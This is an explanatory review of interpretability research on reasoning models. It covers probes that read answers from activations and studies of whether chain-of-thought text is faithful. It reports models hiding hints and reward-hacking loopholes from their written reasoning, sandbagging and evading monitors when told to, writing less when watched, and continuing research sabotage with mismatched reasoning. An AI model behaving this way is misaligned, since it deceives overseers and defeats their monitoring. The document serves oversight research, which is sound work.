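# Mechanistic interpretability of reasoning models: can internal computations serve as a transparent basis for evaluation?

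## What is inside a reasoning model, and why look past its written reasoning?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the numbers a neural network computes internally, with the aim of explaining how it turns its input into its output. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the chain of thought, which is in more or less ordinary language, the model sets up the problem, tries an approach, checks it, and sometimes starts again.

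This text is the obvious thing to read for anyone who has to judge such a model. Developers read it themselves or have other models read it. OpenAI released the reasoning model Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company runs automated monitoring wherever Astra uses tools, and the monitor sees both the chain of thought and the actions.

But the same network writes both the chain of thought and the answer, and since 2023 researchers have collected cases where the chain of thought omits the factor that decided the answer. The internal computation trivially includes that factor, because it produced the answer. Whether anyone can read that computation well enough to base an evaluation on it is a much harder question, and the answer depends on what the computation contains.

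### How a transformer produces a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts over. One round of this computation is called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture that passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen.

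At the bottom of the stack the model looks up a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions:

x′ = x + a + m

Here x is the residual stream at one token as it enters the layer, and x′ is the same stream as it leaves. The term a comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, attention computes how relevant every earlier token is and brings over a weighted mix of information from their vectors. The term m comes from a small network (the "MLP") that processes each token's vector separately, after a has been added.

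After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest token into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If s(i) is the score of token i, its probability is exp(s(i)) divided by the sum of exp(s(j)) over all tokens j. The model draws the next token from these probabilities.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. A 60-layer model that processes 10,000 tokens produces 600,000 residual stream states, and anyone with the model's weights, such as its developer, can record them all. Interpreting them is harder because nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. Training adjusted the weights to improve the model's predictions, and the way the layers encode information is a by-product.

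Researchers can partly decipher that code because the layers add to a shared vector. The sum can hold several pieces of information at once, each along its own direction. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French". Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, to predict a chosen label from activations. In an intervention, researchers change activations to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows that information is present, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether that information affects the output.

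### How a model learns to reason at length

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning. They give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, let it write long attempts, and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the now standard recipe to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone could produce long reasoning with self-correction, but training was slow and the text was badly structured and mixed languages. They fixed these problems by adding a first round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples.

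Researchers disagree about how much the reward stage adds. In some of the experiments that Hu and colleagues survey, a base model caught up with its reasoning version when given enough attempts at each problem, which would mean that the reward mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. In others, the reasoning version found solutions that the base model never produced. Hu and colleagues reconcile these results by arguing that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when earlier training has supplied the basic skills to combine.

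The internal evidence leans towards reasoning models reusing mechanisms from their base models. Researchers have found that directions controlling backtracking (dropping a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point) are already present in base models. Interpretability methods developed on ordinary language models may therefore work on reasoning models too. But reinforcement learning also changes the size of activations in the residual stream, so a probe fitted before that stage could give wrong results afterwards.

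The reward in this recipe scores the final answer, so a chain of thought that leads to the right answer is rewarded even if it misstates or omits parts of how the model got there. Developers could grade the text as well, but this would train the model to write reasoning that scores well, which might make the text even less trustworthy. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind acted on Astra's chain of thought.

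### What fits into one forward pass

To answer "Who is the mother of the singer of *Thriller*?", a model has to identify Michael Jackson and then Katherine Jackson, but it can do this without writing his name. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit reasoning and collects evidence that it runs in stages through the model's layers. In one set of experiments on such two-step questions, early layers identified the middle term and later layers used it to find the answer. Many of the failures occurred because the first step finished too late, leaving too few layers for the second. When the experimenters copied the activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model more layers to work with, some of the wrong answers became right. This intervention is fairly convincing evidence for the staged account because it repairs the fault that the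 account predicts.

A model can also answer correctly without the middle step, because it may have seen the first and last terms together so often that it links them directly. The correct answer is the same whether the model takes this shortcut or reasons in two steps. In work that Pan and colleagues report, questions that allowed such a shortcut produced no internal trace of the middle term, and performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the shortcuts.

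A standard transformer runs each layer once per token, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of implicit reasoning it can do in one pass. Pan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems that require more steps as the input grows, such as working out whether two points in an arbitrarily large network are connected.

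Writing raises the limit on how many successive steps a model can compute. When the model computes a new token, attention gives it access to activations at earlier tokens, but what layer 50 computed at an earlier token is available only to layer 51 and above, not to layer 1. The only route from the top layer back to the bottom is the token the model wrote, which enters the next pass as input. A calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must therefore go through the text at some point, and much of the argument about monitoring depends on this.

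The text is a very narrow channel, though. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the activation behind it has thousands of numbers. Attention also carries information between tokens that never appears in the text. Given this architecture, long serial reasoning should leave traces in the chain of thought, but computation that needs only a few steps can be missing from it entirely.

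(Not every model need obey the limit in this form. Forkast, a trade outlet, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design in which a model can run the same layers several times before it writes a token. That would allow more unwritten steps per token.)

### The hint experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the test that most later work copies. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, neither of them a reasoning model in the present sense, multiple-choice questions with a cue in the prompt that favoured a particular answer. In one version, the user said they thought the answer was, for example, A. In another, A was the correct option in every worked example in the prompt. When the cue favoured a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models' step-by-step explanations gave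 other reasons for the wrong answer. The researchers reviewed 426 such explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

Those models had learned to explain themselves only by imitation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested whether models with long practice at written reasoning would do better. They put each question to the model with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were fairly innocent, like a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. Others were hints a developer would badly want to know about, like a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and counted how often its chain of thought acknowledged the hint, correcting for switches that would have happened by chance.

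Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both did better than the ordinary models in the same comparison, but their written reasoning still usually left out the deciding factor. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments, each with a loophole that gave full reward for a wrong answer. The model learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

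Both experiments establish that the text omitted a cause, since the experimenters put the cause there and saw the answer change. They don't establish that anything in the model was hiding it. A nudge can tilt the probabilities towards option A without any internal step that amounts to "I will use the hint", in much the way that people defend a choice with no idea what prompted it. Telling these cases apart requires a look at the activations. (So does another kind of mismatch, where a model has in effect settled on its answer long before the text gets there.)

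### Does hard work force the reasoning into the open?

A good reply to these findings is that using a hint is easy. The model only has to copy a letter, which it can do in one forward pass without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, generalises this argument. It distinguishes a chain of thought that serves as rationalisation, which the model could do without, from one that serves as computation, which the model needs to complete the task. The harms that worry developers most, such as planning a long piece of sabotage, seem to require the second kind. In the paper's tests, models that needed the chain of thought could disguise what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

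I find no fault with the principle

This is what the architecture would lead us to expect. The argument's weak point is the word "necessary", because it applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. The range of such tasks changes from one generation of models to the next, and it changed a lot with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI published its own measurements at release, and some by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the predecessor.

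| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought (OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| The same ability in UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve with no written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberately failed questions that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, after instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

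The third row bears most directly on the argument from necessity. UK AISI uses competition problems and looks for the difficulty, in minutes of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The institute warns that the figure for Astra may be too high, because some of the problems could have been in its training data. OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, so the direction is hardly in doubt even if the size is. (OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers that setting.)

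Control over the chain of thought matters for a different reason. A model that can shape the text at will can tailor it to a reader. The older GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% on OpenAI's version of the test. One published example pairs a trivia question about an official once known as the "masked man on the white horse" with an instruction to think about anything else. In their chains of thought, GPT-5.5 and Sol expressed concern about the instruction and then reasoned about the question anyway. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answered correctly.

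The last row of the table comes from tests of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to keep a monitor from noticing, which Sol couldn't do. Because the models were following instructions, these tests measure what Astra can do, which may be far from what it tends to do. Another test gives some evidence of its tendencies. OpenAI had Astra attack a decoy system and, in some runs, only told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Astra wrote much less in those runs, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no chain of thought. A monitor that could also see the actions caught all of these attacks.

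Without any pressure to evade, the loss was smaller but real. OpenAI has a second model read the chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra did, for instance whether a hint influenced it, and scores the answers by a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Astra scored below Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. In several test environments the gap nearly closed once OpenAI compared chains of equal length. The gap remained in two environments, where a change that OpenAI had made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This repeats the 2023 result in a far more capable model. But in one of those two environments, which uses health questions with a patient's opinion in the prompt, Astra's final answers cited the opinion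 more often than Sol's did, so a consistent effort to conceal the opinion can't have been what kept it out of the reasoning.

One test clearly supported Emmons and colleagues. OpenAI gave Astra programming work along with a secret maths problem, hard enough that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve it, and asked it to slip the answer into its code unnoticed. Astra could solve such problems while programming, but a monitor with the full record detected the extra reasoning every time. So the principle still held in 2026, but over a narrower range of cases. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that monitorability has decreased, notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". The alternatives it is investigating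 include monitoring activations.

Anthropic had encountered a similar problem some months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, its April model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model lists "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" among the capabilities relevant to risk. Anthropic also warned that the model reasons substantially better within a single forward pass than its predecessors. In one test, Anthropic started the model partway through a record in which an AI system was already undermining a piece of research, and watched whether it would continue. When Mythos Preview continued, its visible reasoning failed to match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The model continued in only a small minority of runs, so the 65% is based on few cases, but it is still a large jump between closely related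 models. Anthropic's system card for the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, has a section on control over the chain of thought under the heading of evasive abilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Three things to evaluate

People want to look inside a reasoning model for different reasons. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question correctly, and the prompt happens to contain the answer key.

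An examiner might ask about the quality of the reasoning, including whether the model worked through the chemistry and whether its steps support the conclusion. Someone else might care about honesty, meaning whether the chain of thought reflects what produced the answer, including the answer key. A safety team will mostly want to know the model's dispositions, meaning whether it would use a leaked key again with more at stake and nobody watching.

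The quality of a model's reasoning, the honesty of its written account, and its dispositions can vary independently. A chain of thought can contain correct chemistry but misrepresent how the model reached its answer, if the model took the answer from the key and built the argument afterwards. It can also be an honest record of bad reasoning. Even a true and competent account today may reveal little about how the model will behave next month as an autonomous agent. Each property also requires different evidence. Assessing quality requires a way to distinguish reasoning from a shortcut, assessing honesty requires comparing the text with the activations behind it, and assessing dispositions requires evidence that stays informative in untested situations. A method can work well for one of these and be useless for the others, and claims about "reading the model's mind" often don't specify which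 is meant.

### What internal evidence has to satisfy

Suppose a researcher reports a signal from inside a model, such as a probe whose score rises when the model is being deceptive. The signal should meet five requirements before anyone grades, restricts or releases a model based on it.

- Validity: the signal measures what it is named after. A "deception" probe fails this if it responds to any passage about crime, including a truthful summary of a detective novel.
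- Causal use: the model acts on the information. A probe might recover the correct answer from an activation that no later layer draws on, so that erasing the information leaves the output exactly as it was.
- Coverage: silence means absence. A detector that learned from outright false statements may stay quiet while a model misleads by leaving out one crucial fact.
- Transfer: the signal holds on new models and tasks. A probe that someone fitted on short maths problems may score no better than guessing on a week of autonomous programming.
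- Checkability: others can repeat the reading. If a developer reports a result from secret weights with an unpublished detector, outsiders can only take its word.

Internal evidence has to improve on the written chain of thought, which doesn't meet the listed requirements either. In the hint experiments, the chain of thought failed on coverage. The sandbagging monitor caught nearly all the sandbagging from Sol but only about a tenth from Astra, so it failed to transfer across a single generation. The great strength of written reasoning should be checkability, since reading it takes no special tools, but that depends on the developer showing it. When UK AISI tested Astra through the interface ordinary users have, which provides summaries instead of the raw reasoning, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

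## Can a probe tell when a model has settled on its answer?

The final answer is a convenient first thing to look for in a model's activations, because researchers can easily check a probe's prediction against the answer the model eventually gives. If a probe can predict that answer long before the chain of thought reaches it, some of the reasoning written in between may not have influenced the result.

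### How to build a probe

Researchers let a model answer a set of questions and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They label each recording with the answer the model eventually gave, even if it was wrong, because the probe is meant to predict the model's answer, not necessarily the correct one. Then they train the probe on some of the questions and test it on the others. An activation has thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred training examples by coincidence. Only its accuracy on the held-out questions shows whether it has learned a pattern that generalizes.

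The usual choice is a linear probe. Given an activation h, it computes a score for each possible answer k:

s(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

Here w(k) is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means that the probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b(k) is a constant. The probe converts the scores to probabilities with the same exponential formula that the model uses for tokens. Training adjusts w and b but not the model. Researchers like simple probes because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer by itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the model.

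Yes-or-no questions allow an even simpler recipe. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, averaged the activations from all the training questions that a model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The researchers scored each new activation by how closely its direction matched w. They recorded every activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began to write. They tested five ordinary chat models on four tasks, such as spotting anachronisms or judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

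The probe's AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, and ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport. It was lowest on short logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped the models most on these puzzles, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, from 65% to 90%. The probe therefore did worst where the models had most to work out, which would be expected if it detects an answer the model has already formed.

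Models can still change an early answer. They mostly kept their answers when the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, but with a subtly wrong chain they switched in 52% to 78% of the anachronism questions, a task on which the probe had been almost perfect. The researchers also added multiples of w to the activations while the models wrote. This flipped many answers, and in one case the model reached the new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But the intervention continued while the model wrote the answer itself, so it may partly have pushed the model towards a word rather than changed an earlier decision.

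Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms and was considerably lower elsewhere, and adding w had almost no effect. They suspect that a reasoning model works out more of its answer while it writes. Testing that requires a probe that tracks the answer through the whole chain.

### Reading the answer at any point in the chain

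In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a probe for two much larger reasoning models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer. The probe had to predict the model's final answer from only the activations up to some point in the chain.

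Linear probes hardly worked. The best one predicted R1's answer on MMLU-Redux 31.85% of the time, when chance was about 28%. The linear probes of Cox and colleagues succeeded, but they always read the same token, just after the model had processed the question. In the middle of a chain, the latest token might be a comma or half of a chemical name, and its activation may mostly encode whatever comes next. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model encodes its answer only at certain tokens. A probe that reads a single token will therefore usually miss it.

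They therefore used an attention probe, which looks at all the tokens so far and learns which ones deserve weight. In its basic form it computes:

a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(u))

s(k) = w(k) · Σ a(t) h(t) + b(k)

Here h(t) is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all tokens up to the current point. Training finds a vector q that gives a high weight a(t) to tokens likely to carry the answer. The weighted average of the activations then goes through a linear probe. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each layer and trained it on chains cut off at random points so that it would work at any length.

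The best attention probe for R1 was right 87.98% of the time on held-out MMLU-Redux questions. That figure averages over all positions, including the last part of the chain, where the text often reveals the answer.

An attention probe has more freedom than a linear one, which again raises the worry that it solves the questions itself. As a check, the researchers trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. I don't think this does much to rule out the worry, because random labels teach a probe nothing it can use on new questions, so even a very powerful probe would have failed.

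### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other methods to find out how much the text disclosed at each point. In forced answering, they cut the chain of thought short, inserted the start of a final answer, and read off the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They also gave the text so far to a chain-of-thought monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to name the option the model seemed to be heading for or reply "N/A".

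On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were often right from the start of the chain, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing what looks like deliberation without disclosing an answer that its activations already show with high confidence. Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word isn't meant to suggest deception.

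To quantify this, they also calculated how fast each method's accuracy was rising for each 5% of the chain, and took the average difference between the monitor and the other two methods.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
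| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the monitor gains on the probe throughout the chain, the average difference in slope is just the gap at the start minus the gap at the end. A rate of 0.417 means the gap narrowed by about 42 percentage points. A rate near zero means the gap stayed about the same, which could happen even if the monitor was far behind the whole time. On the hard questions, R1's rate falls almost to zero, while GPT-OSS's is still about half its MMLU-Redux rate. The claim that models reason genuinely when questions are hard therefore fits R1 much better than GPT-OSS.

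Part of the gap also comes from the monitor's instructions. The researchers told it not to solve the question, to treat mere discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" when in doubt. These rules make sense for measuring what the text discloses, but they mean the monitor can hardly score at the start, when there is no text to go on. The probe has no such restriction. R1 gets most MMLU-Redux questions right, so anyone who knew the correct answers could predict R1's choices quite well from the question alone.

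The comparison between easy and hard questions has another problem, because the researchers trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, the R1 probe was right 68% of the time and the GPT-OSS probe only 51%, so low early scores there might reflect a probe that transfers badly. But forced answering, which requires no training, also started low on the hard questions, so I am fairly confident that the contrast is real, at least for R1.

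Model size had a similar effect. The researchers ran the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) through 64% and 72% to 73% for the largest (32 billion), still well below R1's 88%. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. This fits the idea that a small model has to reason through questions R1 can answer from memory. But the evidence is rather messy. At 14 billion parameters, the probes failed at most layers, possibly because training was unstable. The small models are also built on a different base model from R1, so they differ in more than size.

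### One question, step by step

One MMLU-Redux question asks what Python 3 outputs for "print tuple[0]", where the tuple is ('abcd', 786, 2.23, 'John', 70.2). Python 2 prints the first item, abcd, but Python 3 gives an error because it requires parentheses around whatever is printed.

At the beginning of R1's chain of thought, the probe predicts option B, which incorrectly follows the Python 2 rule. As R1 goes through the options one by one, the probe's confidence in B rises to 90%. At step 38, R1 considers that the question is about Python 3 and identifies the difference in syntax. At about the same point, the probe's prediction changes from B to C.

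Boppana and colleagues present this as an example of genuine reasoning, since the text and the activations change together. They contrast it with a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", where the probe assigns more than 90% probability to one option as soon as R1 has processed the question. R1 still writes that it needs to "recall the term" and discusses all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stays the same.

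The Python example also shows that a high probe reading doesn't guarantee that R1 has settled on its answer. Shortly before step 38, the probe's confidence in B was as high as its confidence in the answer to the history question, so the reading alone could not distinguish an answer R1 would keep from one it was about to drop.

### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues state in their abstract that these changes of course occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. This suggests the phrases are more than a habit of style, since a habit would appear just as often when the answer was already fixed.

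Their own counts are less clear-cut. They had the monitor mark every step at which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. The probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux. Those chains had 0.020 of these changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in all the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096.

So a change of course is about twice as common per step in chains where the probe's confidence fell below 90% at some point. This association is real but much weaker than "almost exclusively" implies. Given R1's overall rate of 0.038, roughly 15% of its changes of course must have come from chains in which the probe's confidence never fell that low. The comparison group is also broader than the abstract suggests, because it includes every chain with such a dip, even those without any large shift.

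If a "wait" reflects a change inside the model, the two should also occur close together. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top option and checked whether a written reconsideration followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The pattern changed substantially with other windows and thresholds. For monitoring, a "wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model is uncertain about the question in general, but it doesn't establish that the model has just changed its mind.

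### Stopping the model early

If the answer is already fixed, the rest of the chain wastes computing power, so a practical test of the probe is whether it can be used to stop the chain early. This requires the probe to be well calibrated, meaning that when it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The R1 probe was close to this on both MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. The GPT-OSS probe was well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

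Goodfire gives the results of stopping as soon as the probe reaches 95% confidence and taking the probe's top option as the answer:

| Model and questions | Tokens saved | Accuracy, relative to the full chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

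The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, while the main text reports 50% on GPQA-Diamond with a confidence threshold of 80%, which keeps 97% of the accuracy. How much of a chain counts as superfluous depends on how many extra mistakes one will accept.

### A sudden jump and a long tail

Multiple-choice questions make early guessing easy. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only chains of thought that the model needed, excluding every case in which it could answer correctly without one. They used three mid-sized reasoning models and included open-ended mathematics and logic problems.

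They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded p(i), the model's confidence in its top answer after sentence i. The improvement due to that sentence is

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i−1)

The researchers call the sentence with the largest improvement the commitment boundary. Every chain has a largest improvement, so finding one proves nothing by itself, but this boundary was sharp. For GPT-OSS 20B on a set of competition problems, the largest improvement was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence mostly stayed near its starting level, then jumped close to its final level in one sentence.

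Many chains continued long after the jump. In Google's Gemma 4 model, the jump came after only 13% to 23% of the tokens, depending on the type of problem, and in GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Before the jump, models sometimes assigned fair confidence to one or more other answers and then switched, so the early part of the chain contained real revision. After the jump, the text often contained a lot of hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer barely changed.

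In these results, the model family matters more than difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a strong effect of difficulty. The choice of cases could explain some of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model can answer straight away, which removed much of what makes easy questions different from hard ones.

To see whether the tail mattered, they altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's chains on problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the tail, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they left the earlier part intact and changed 20% of the numbers in the tail, it kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half the numbers instead, these figures fell to 27% and 72%. The tail clearly matters less than the earlier part, but Scalena and colleagues go too far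 in saying that it has "little to no impact", because changing half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers.

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained attention probes to detect from the activations whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. The probes don't have to identify the answer, so they also work on open-ended problems. They were trained on one set of mathematics problems and mostly transferred well to others. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probe fired at the boundary or shortly afterwards in 92% of chains on the original set and in 69% to 97% on three others. Results were worst for Gemma 4, where the probe missed a quarter of the boundaries even on the set used for training.

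Stopping at the probe's signal worked less well on logic puzzles, where it cut only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. If the probe had fired only after the model settled on its answer, stopping there should have barely affected accuracy, so it must have fired too early fairly often.

### A broader but rougher measurement

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven sets of problems using the logit lens, which needs no trained probe. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into token probabilities as if the activation came from the last layer. At the end of each reasoning step, the researchers counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text.

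The internal signal and the text matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches that the detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal hardly changed while the text continued. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting the chain at one of them did less damage than cutting it at a random step. This supports the view that the chain continues for many steps after the answer has formed.

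The 61.9% is harder to interpret. It includes mismatches in both directions, and the logit lens is best at showing what a model is about to write. At the end of a step, that's usually the start of another sentence, so a low reading doesn't mean the model is undecided. The results on one set of questions, MMLU-Pro, look particularly suspicious. The readings matched the text on about 90% of steps for four models and on 13% to 25% for the other five, with no obvious connection to size or training. This split could easily come from how the measure handles the format of the answers.

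Three pairs of models allow a cleaner comparison, because each consists of an ordinary model and a version trained to imitate R1's reasoning. This training had no consistent effect on how often text and signal agreed, but at 32 billion parameters it changed the type of mismatch. Steps with a stable signal fell from 57.6% of the total to 37.4%, while confident disagreement between signal and text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor tuned to catch idle text after the answer would miss much of this confident disagreement.

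### What does it mean that the model "knows"?

Someone with access to R1's activations can use the probe to predict its answer to the history question before R1 writes a word. This could be true in at least two ways even if R1 has not yet settled on an answer.

One problem is that a probe may detect the next word instead of the model's final answer. Suppose a model comparing several suspects is about to write "it could also be Anna", but will eventually answer "Tom". Just before "Anna", the activation has to contain whatever the model needs to write that name, so a probe may find "Anna" there rather than "Tom". Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidates. At the token before a wrong candidate's name, they trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. For a small Qwen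 model, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). On the same puzzles, a probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model's conclusion first named that answer, and right 85.7% of the time one token before.

This is a serious warning about probes that read a single token in the middle of a chain. It applies less to the MMLU-Redux result, where the probe was often right before R1 had written anything. Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to that setting, using a reasoning model, MMLU questions and a probe that attends to the whole chain so far, and found the final answer far easier to read than the next candidate. They can't say why the order reversed, because the model, the task and the probe all changed at once, and their attempt at a matched comparison failed when one of the probes didn't train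 properly.

The other possibility is that the probe predicts the answer before the model has settled on it. After R1 has processed a question, its activations contain the topic, the key terms and various associations with the four options. The probe was trained on thousands of earlier questions together with the options R1 finally chose, so it could learn to combine these associations into a prediction even if R1 hasn't yet combined them.

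Forced answering is a partial check on this. If R1 gives the same option when someone cuts it off, it could at least reach that answer from that point. But the model can do some further computation while it processes the inserted text, so it may give an answer it hadn't formed before the interruption. Scalena and colleagues say their results concern the answer a model "would commit to if forced".

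The two methods sometimes disagree. When they disagreed early in the chains on MMLU-Redux, forced answering was right more often for R1, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. For the smallest R1 imitator, the probe was right much more often throughout the chain. In the cases where the probe was right, it named an answer that the model would give later but didn't give when forced. Boppana and colleagues suspect that the abrupt interruption disrupts small models. The probe might equally have predicted the answer before the model settled on it, and these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

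Even the answer a model would give if interrupted may still change, as happened when R1 dropped option B in the Python question. It's safer to say that the model leans towards an answer at a given point, and that on easy questions it usually keeps that answer. It can still be sensible for the model to continue reasoning, just as someone who is fairly sure of a sum may check it anyway. A probe that detects option B also doesn't show why the model prefers it. The preference could come from a recalled fact or a hint in the prompt.

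## Can activations reveal a motive that the written reasoning leaves out?

To test whether activations distinguish answers that came from a hint from answers the model would have given anyway, researchers need examples of both. They can get these examples by asking each question with and without a hint, as in the original hint experiments. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used such pairs in *Catching rationalization in the act* to train probes for motivated reasoning, their term for cases where a model adopts the hinted answer and argues for it without acknowledging the hint.

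### How two answers become a label

The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU (general knowledge), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The researchers asked the model each question once without a hint and then once per option with a hint favouring that option, so a question with four options produced five prompts.

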